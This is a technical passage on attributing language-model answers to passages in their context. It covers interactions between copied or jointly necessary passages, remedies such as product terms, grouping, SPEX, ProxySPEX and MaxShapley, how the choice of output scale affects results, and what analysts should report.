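Copies are only one kind of interaction. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of up to six keywords in questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. They replaced a keyword's internal representation with an average one instead of deleting the keyword. Their data cover 1,060 questions and 4,128 keyword pairs, all for Llama-3.1-8B.

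Their score is a margin, the wrong name's average log-probability per token minus the right name's. If both names have the same number of tokens, the margin is the log-odds of the wrong name against the right one, divided by that number. If the names differ in length, the margin is not proportional to the log-odds, and a keyword that shifts both names' total log-probabilities equally can still change it.

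They measured each keyword's effect as the fall in the margin when they removed it from the full question. A pair counts as competing if the two effects have opposite signs and both exceed 0.10 in absolute value. For synergy or redundancy, both keywords must favour the wrong name. The interaction is the effect of removing both keywords minus the sum of their separate effects, and it must be above 0.10 for synergy or below −0.10 for redundancy. This must hold in the full question and on average over all settings of the other keywords.

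| Share of keyword pairs | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| Redundancy | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Synergy | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Other | 76.1% | 70.9% |

Because the rule uses the effects of removal, its interaction has the opposite sign to the interaction contrast. For the jointly necessary pair from the start of this section, removing either passage lowers the output by 6.84, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 6.84 − 6.84 − 6.84 = −6.84. The rule would label that pair redundant. Exact copies fall under "Other", because removing either one alone has no effect. The table therefore can't show that synergy, in the sense of passages that need each other, is rare. An analyst who borrows the labels should first check the sign convention.

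Requiring agreement between the full question and the average setting is a sensible precaution, since a pair's contrast can vary a lot with the rest of the context. The cutoff of 0.10 is more arbitrary. Halving it raises the share of competing pairs in wrongly answered questions from 19.3% to 26.6%, and doubling it lowers the share to 9.9%. At all three cutoffs, competing pairs were more common in wrongly answered questions than in correctly answered ones.

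Competing keywords need not interact. In a follow-up on 91 wrongly answered questions, Tong and colleagues sampled new answers after removing one or both keywords in a strongly competing pair. The model gave the right name 37.9% of the time with both keywords present, 52.4% without the misleading one, 15.4% without the helpful one, and 25.9% with neither. The interaction computed from these averages is −0.04 in probability and +0.06 in log-odds, so the keywords' effects were large, opposite and nearly additive. Individual questions may have had larger interactions that cancelled in the average.

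Pairs are not always enough, since combinations of three or more keywords accounted for nearly 30% of the total size of all interactions, for both right and wrong answers.

### Adding product terms for a few passages

The simplest repair is to add the product v_i v_j to the surrogate for each pair that might interact. For two exact copies this makes the fit exact:

log-odds = −3.89 + 6.84v₁ + 6.84v₂ − 6.84v₁v₂

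Each passage's coefficient is now its effect when the other passage is absent. To keep the average effect of 3.42, the analyst can code the masks as −½ and +½ before multiplying. The coefficient of the product is −6.84 under either coding.

A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few dozen masks. A shortlist of five passages has only ten pairs, and 32 runs cover every combination of passages. However, the shortlist can miss a decisive fact that is repeated in the context. Four copies of such a fact have weights of only 0.85 each, so several passages of moderate importance could outrank all four and keep them off the shortlist. Adding any passages that repeat the content of the answer, whatever their weights, helps prevent this.

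Pairwise terms are also not enough for larger groups. For four exact copies, adding product terms for all pairs raises R² from 0.27 to 0.67, and explaining the remaining variance requires three-way and four-way terms.

LASSO penalises products more heavily than single passages. With the −½ and +½ coding, a product takes the values −¼ and +¼ and has a variance of 1/16, so the penalty subtracts 16α from its coefficient, compared with 4α from a passage's weight. At α = 0.01, a product's coefficient shrinks by 0.16. In the ferry example, the average contrast between Fares and Review is 0.115 in probability, so the penalty would erase it. In log-odds, the average contrast is −0.87 and would shrink only to −0.71. An analyst who has all 32 combinations can compute the contrasts directly, without a penalty.

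### Grouping copies and deleting them together

If several passages state the same fact, the analyst can treat them as one unit and use a single coin toss to keep or delete them all. The group of four copies then gets the full weight of 6.84, and the additive fit is exact. Grouping also raises the number of masks that delete all four copies from about 2 in 32 to about 16. With a separate toss for each copy, everything the analyst learns about the fact depends on those two masks.

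An analyst who has already run separate masks can get the same weight without new runs by replacing the four columns with one that is 1 when any copy is present. For jointly necessary passages, the column should be 1 only when all are present. These columns are less reliable than grouped masks because they depend on the few masks that remove or keep the whole group.

Finding the copies is the hard part, and Yuan and colleagues automated it with a vision-language model. The model writes down the fact in a given region and the exact numbers or names that express it. A text search then finds other blocks that might contain the fact, the model checks whether each one states it, and the method hides every block that does. For three models, this lowered the share of correct answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%, which closed 78% of the gap between hiding one region and hiding every region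 the annotators had marked.

The detector found about half of the pages with copies, short of the 70% target that Yuan and colleagues had set, but the method still worked fairly well on the six-page inputs because they contained few copies. Hiding every block that contains one of the key numbers or names needs no checking and lowered survival further, to 8–21%. But a figure such as "41%" can occur many times in a report with unrelated meanings, and this approach hid three times as much area as the checked version. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked version.

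Grouping can reveal a missed copy by raising its weight. If the analyst groups three of four copies, the group and the missed copy become a redundant pair with weights of 3.42 each. The missed copy's weight was 0.85 before grouping, so a sudden rise is a reason to read the passage and perhaps add it to the group.

Grouping passages that state the same fact can show which fact mattered, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that deleting one copy, the other or both cannot settle this either. Grouping a price list with the calendar that explains it would also hide that the model needs both, so an analyst should group passages because they say the same thing, not merely because they interact.

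### Searching for interactions across the whole context

SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, searches for interactions without a shortlist of candidates. Its surrogate is a sum of parity terms, one for each set of passages that matters. A term adds its coefficient when the mask deletes an even number of passages from the set and subtracts it when the number is odd. The term for a single passage works like an ordinary weight, and terms for larger sets represent interactions.

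Testing every set of passages is impossible, so SPEX runs masks in structured batches. It uses the results of each batch to compute sums for 256 bins, each combining the coefficients of many sets. If few sets matter, most bins contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the batch, switching particular passages between kept and deleted each time. The set a coefficient belongs to determines which repeats reverse its sign, so a decoder for error-correcting codes can identify the set from the pattern of sign changes.

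In one context of 128 sentences, the three sentences human annotators marked as necessary for the answer ranked as the most important three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reconstructed the model's output on long inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. Their own method, ProxySPEX, fits equally well with about a tenth as many. They noticed that when a large set of features matters, its subsets usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the results of random masks and then converts them into parity terms. About 200 terms are usually enough. Its R² on new masks was about 15–25% higher than that of LASSO, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. ProxySPEX does worse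 when a large set matters but its subsets do not.

ProxySPEX suits groups of copies better than SPEX does. Four exact copies produce 15 parity terms of 0.43 each, and ten copies produce 1,023 terms of 0.007 each. These terms are not sparse, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity. ProxySPEX requires the subsets of a group to matter, which is true of copies, and a tree can represent the group with one split per copy. But with ten copies, each kept with probability one half, the answer disappears in only one mask in 1,024, so a surrogate that ignores the copied fact would still have a high R² if other passages had any effect.

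Both papers use a film-review task and measure the classifier's raw score for a positive review. That score has no upper limit, so the interactions in this task can't come from a probability ceiling. They can come from phrases like "never fails", which has a positive meaning that neither word has alone.

The question-answering results are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues' prompt asks for answers as short as possible, and the probability of a short answer can easily get close to 1. Their score is a log-probability, so some of the gain over additive methods may come from the curvature of that scale. In the papers, the additive methods are fit to the same score, so the comparison can't show how much a linear surrogate in log-odds would have recovered.

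Butler and colleagues also describe their score for these tasks inconsistently, as perplexity in the main text and log-perplexity in the appendix. Effects that add on one scale generally do not add on the other, so anyone who wants to reproduce the interactions would need to know which score they used.

### A score with substitution built in

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, start from a different problem, which is how an AI search engine might pay the websites it draws on. They note that leave-one-out scores give too little to sources that repeat each other. Their method makes no deletions. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then

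U(I) = Σ_j w_j × max over i in I of v_ij

where I is the set of sources, w_j is the weight of key point j, and v_ij is the support that source i gives it. Only the best source for each key point counts, so a second copy adds nothing.

Credit is the Shapley value of this function, which we can compute by sorting the ratings. Suppose three sources support one key point with ratings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. We split the first 0.2 equally among all three, split the next 0.3 equally between the two highest-rated, and give the last 0.1 to the highest-rated. The credits are about 0.32, 0.22 and 0.07, which add up to 0.6 before rounding. Four exact copies with a rating of 1 get 0.25 each, whereas their credit disappears with the additive surrogate.

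On questions with six sources each, the method agreed well with human judgements of relevance. It used less than 6% of the tokens needed to compute Shapley values by generating and grading a new answer for every subset. Grading whole answers was also erratic, and two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

For context attribution, the main weakness is that the ratings measure whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it. A passage can receive full credit even if the model could have stated the fact without it. Taking the maximum also ignores reinforcement within a key point. If Fares has a rating of 0.6 for "£12" and Calendar has 0.2, together they still get 0.6, although in the ferry example Calendar raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80 when Fares is present. Splitting the answer into two key points, the peak fare and the rule for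 Sundays, would give Calendar its own credit but treat the two sources' contributions as separate. Patel and colleagues list extra credit for sources that corroborate each other as future work.

Shapley values computed from deletions would also keep the total fixed. On the log-odds scale, four exact copies would get 1.71 each, and so would four jointly necessary passages, so these values are no better than the additive weights for distinguishing the two cases.

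### Choosing among the remedies

The table compares the costs for a context of 100 passages. A "run" is one pass of the model over an ablated prompt.

| Remedy | Cost | Score | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product terms for five passages | 32 runs after the first fit | Any | The shortlist can miss copies with small weights |
| Grouping copies | A search for copies, then about 32 runs | Any | Missed copies; no credit for individual copies |
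| SPEX | About 20,000 runs | Raw class score or log-probability per token | Many small interactions |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs | Raw class score or (log-)perplexity | Large sets whose subsets do not matter |
| MaxShapley | No runs; one rating per passage and key point | Rated support | Passages that work only together; facts the model already knew |

For most questions about a prompt, it makes sense to look for copies first, group them, refit the surrogate, and then run all combinations of the few units that matter most. The larger searches are worthwhile when interactions could be anywhere, as when the units are single words, or when each run takes little compute.

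None of these remedies avoids the choice of scale. Suppose an analyst groups the copies of the fare into one unit that raises the log-odds from −3.89 to 2.94, and another passage adds 2 to the log-odds whether or not the group is present. The contrast between the group and the other passage is 0 in log-odds, −0.07 in probability and −1.84 in log-probability. Grouping handles the redundancy among the copies, but a search on log-probability would still find a strong interaction with the other passage. MaxShapley depends on a scale too. If the rating model compressed its high ratings, the order of sources on each key point would stay the same but the credits would change.

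### What to report

An interaction can also depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between words in multiple-choice questions on the log-odds scale, then made trivial changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions in their case studies changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Each of their interactions adds and subtracts the scores of many masks, which can magnify small fluctuations, so average contrasts between passages may be steadier. Still, an analyst should repeat the key masks with a reworded instruction before relying on an interaction.

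A reader needs the following to judge the result:

- the output scale, including any division by length, any clipping and the size of the penalty
- the contrast for each pair discussed, on at least two scales and with the other important passages both present and absent
- the surrogate's error on held-out masks, in units of probability as well as in its own units
- the measured answer probability for every combination of the passages under discussion
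- the passages that the analyst grouped, and the reason for grouping them

The measured probabilities matter most, because readers can use them to compute everything else about those passages on any scale. With four passages, there are only 16 probabilities. Those near 0 or 1 should appear as log-odds, because rounding 0.9996 to 1.00 in a table loses information.

The contrasts in log p and −log(1−p) are a good check on an interaction's direction, but a general reader may find probability and log-odds easier to follow. Here are the contrasts for the ferry example, first with the third passage absent and then with it present:

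| | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares and Calendar | +0.49, +0.30 | +0.29, +0.05 | +1.53, +2.08 |
| Fares and Review | +0.21, +0.02 | −1.61, −1.84 | −1.15, −0.60 |
| Calendar and Review | +0.04, −0.15 | −0.29, −0.52 | −0.24, +0.31 |

An analyst can say without qualification that Fares and Calendar reinforce each other, but should add "in log-odds" or "in log-probability" when saying that Fares and Review partly duplicate each other. For Calendar and Review, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale and, in probability and log-odds, on whether Fares is present. The report should give the interaction on all three scales, with and without Fares, and make no general claim about the pair.
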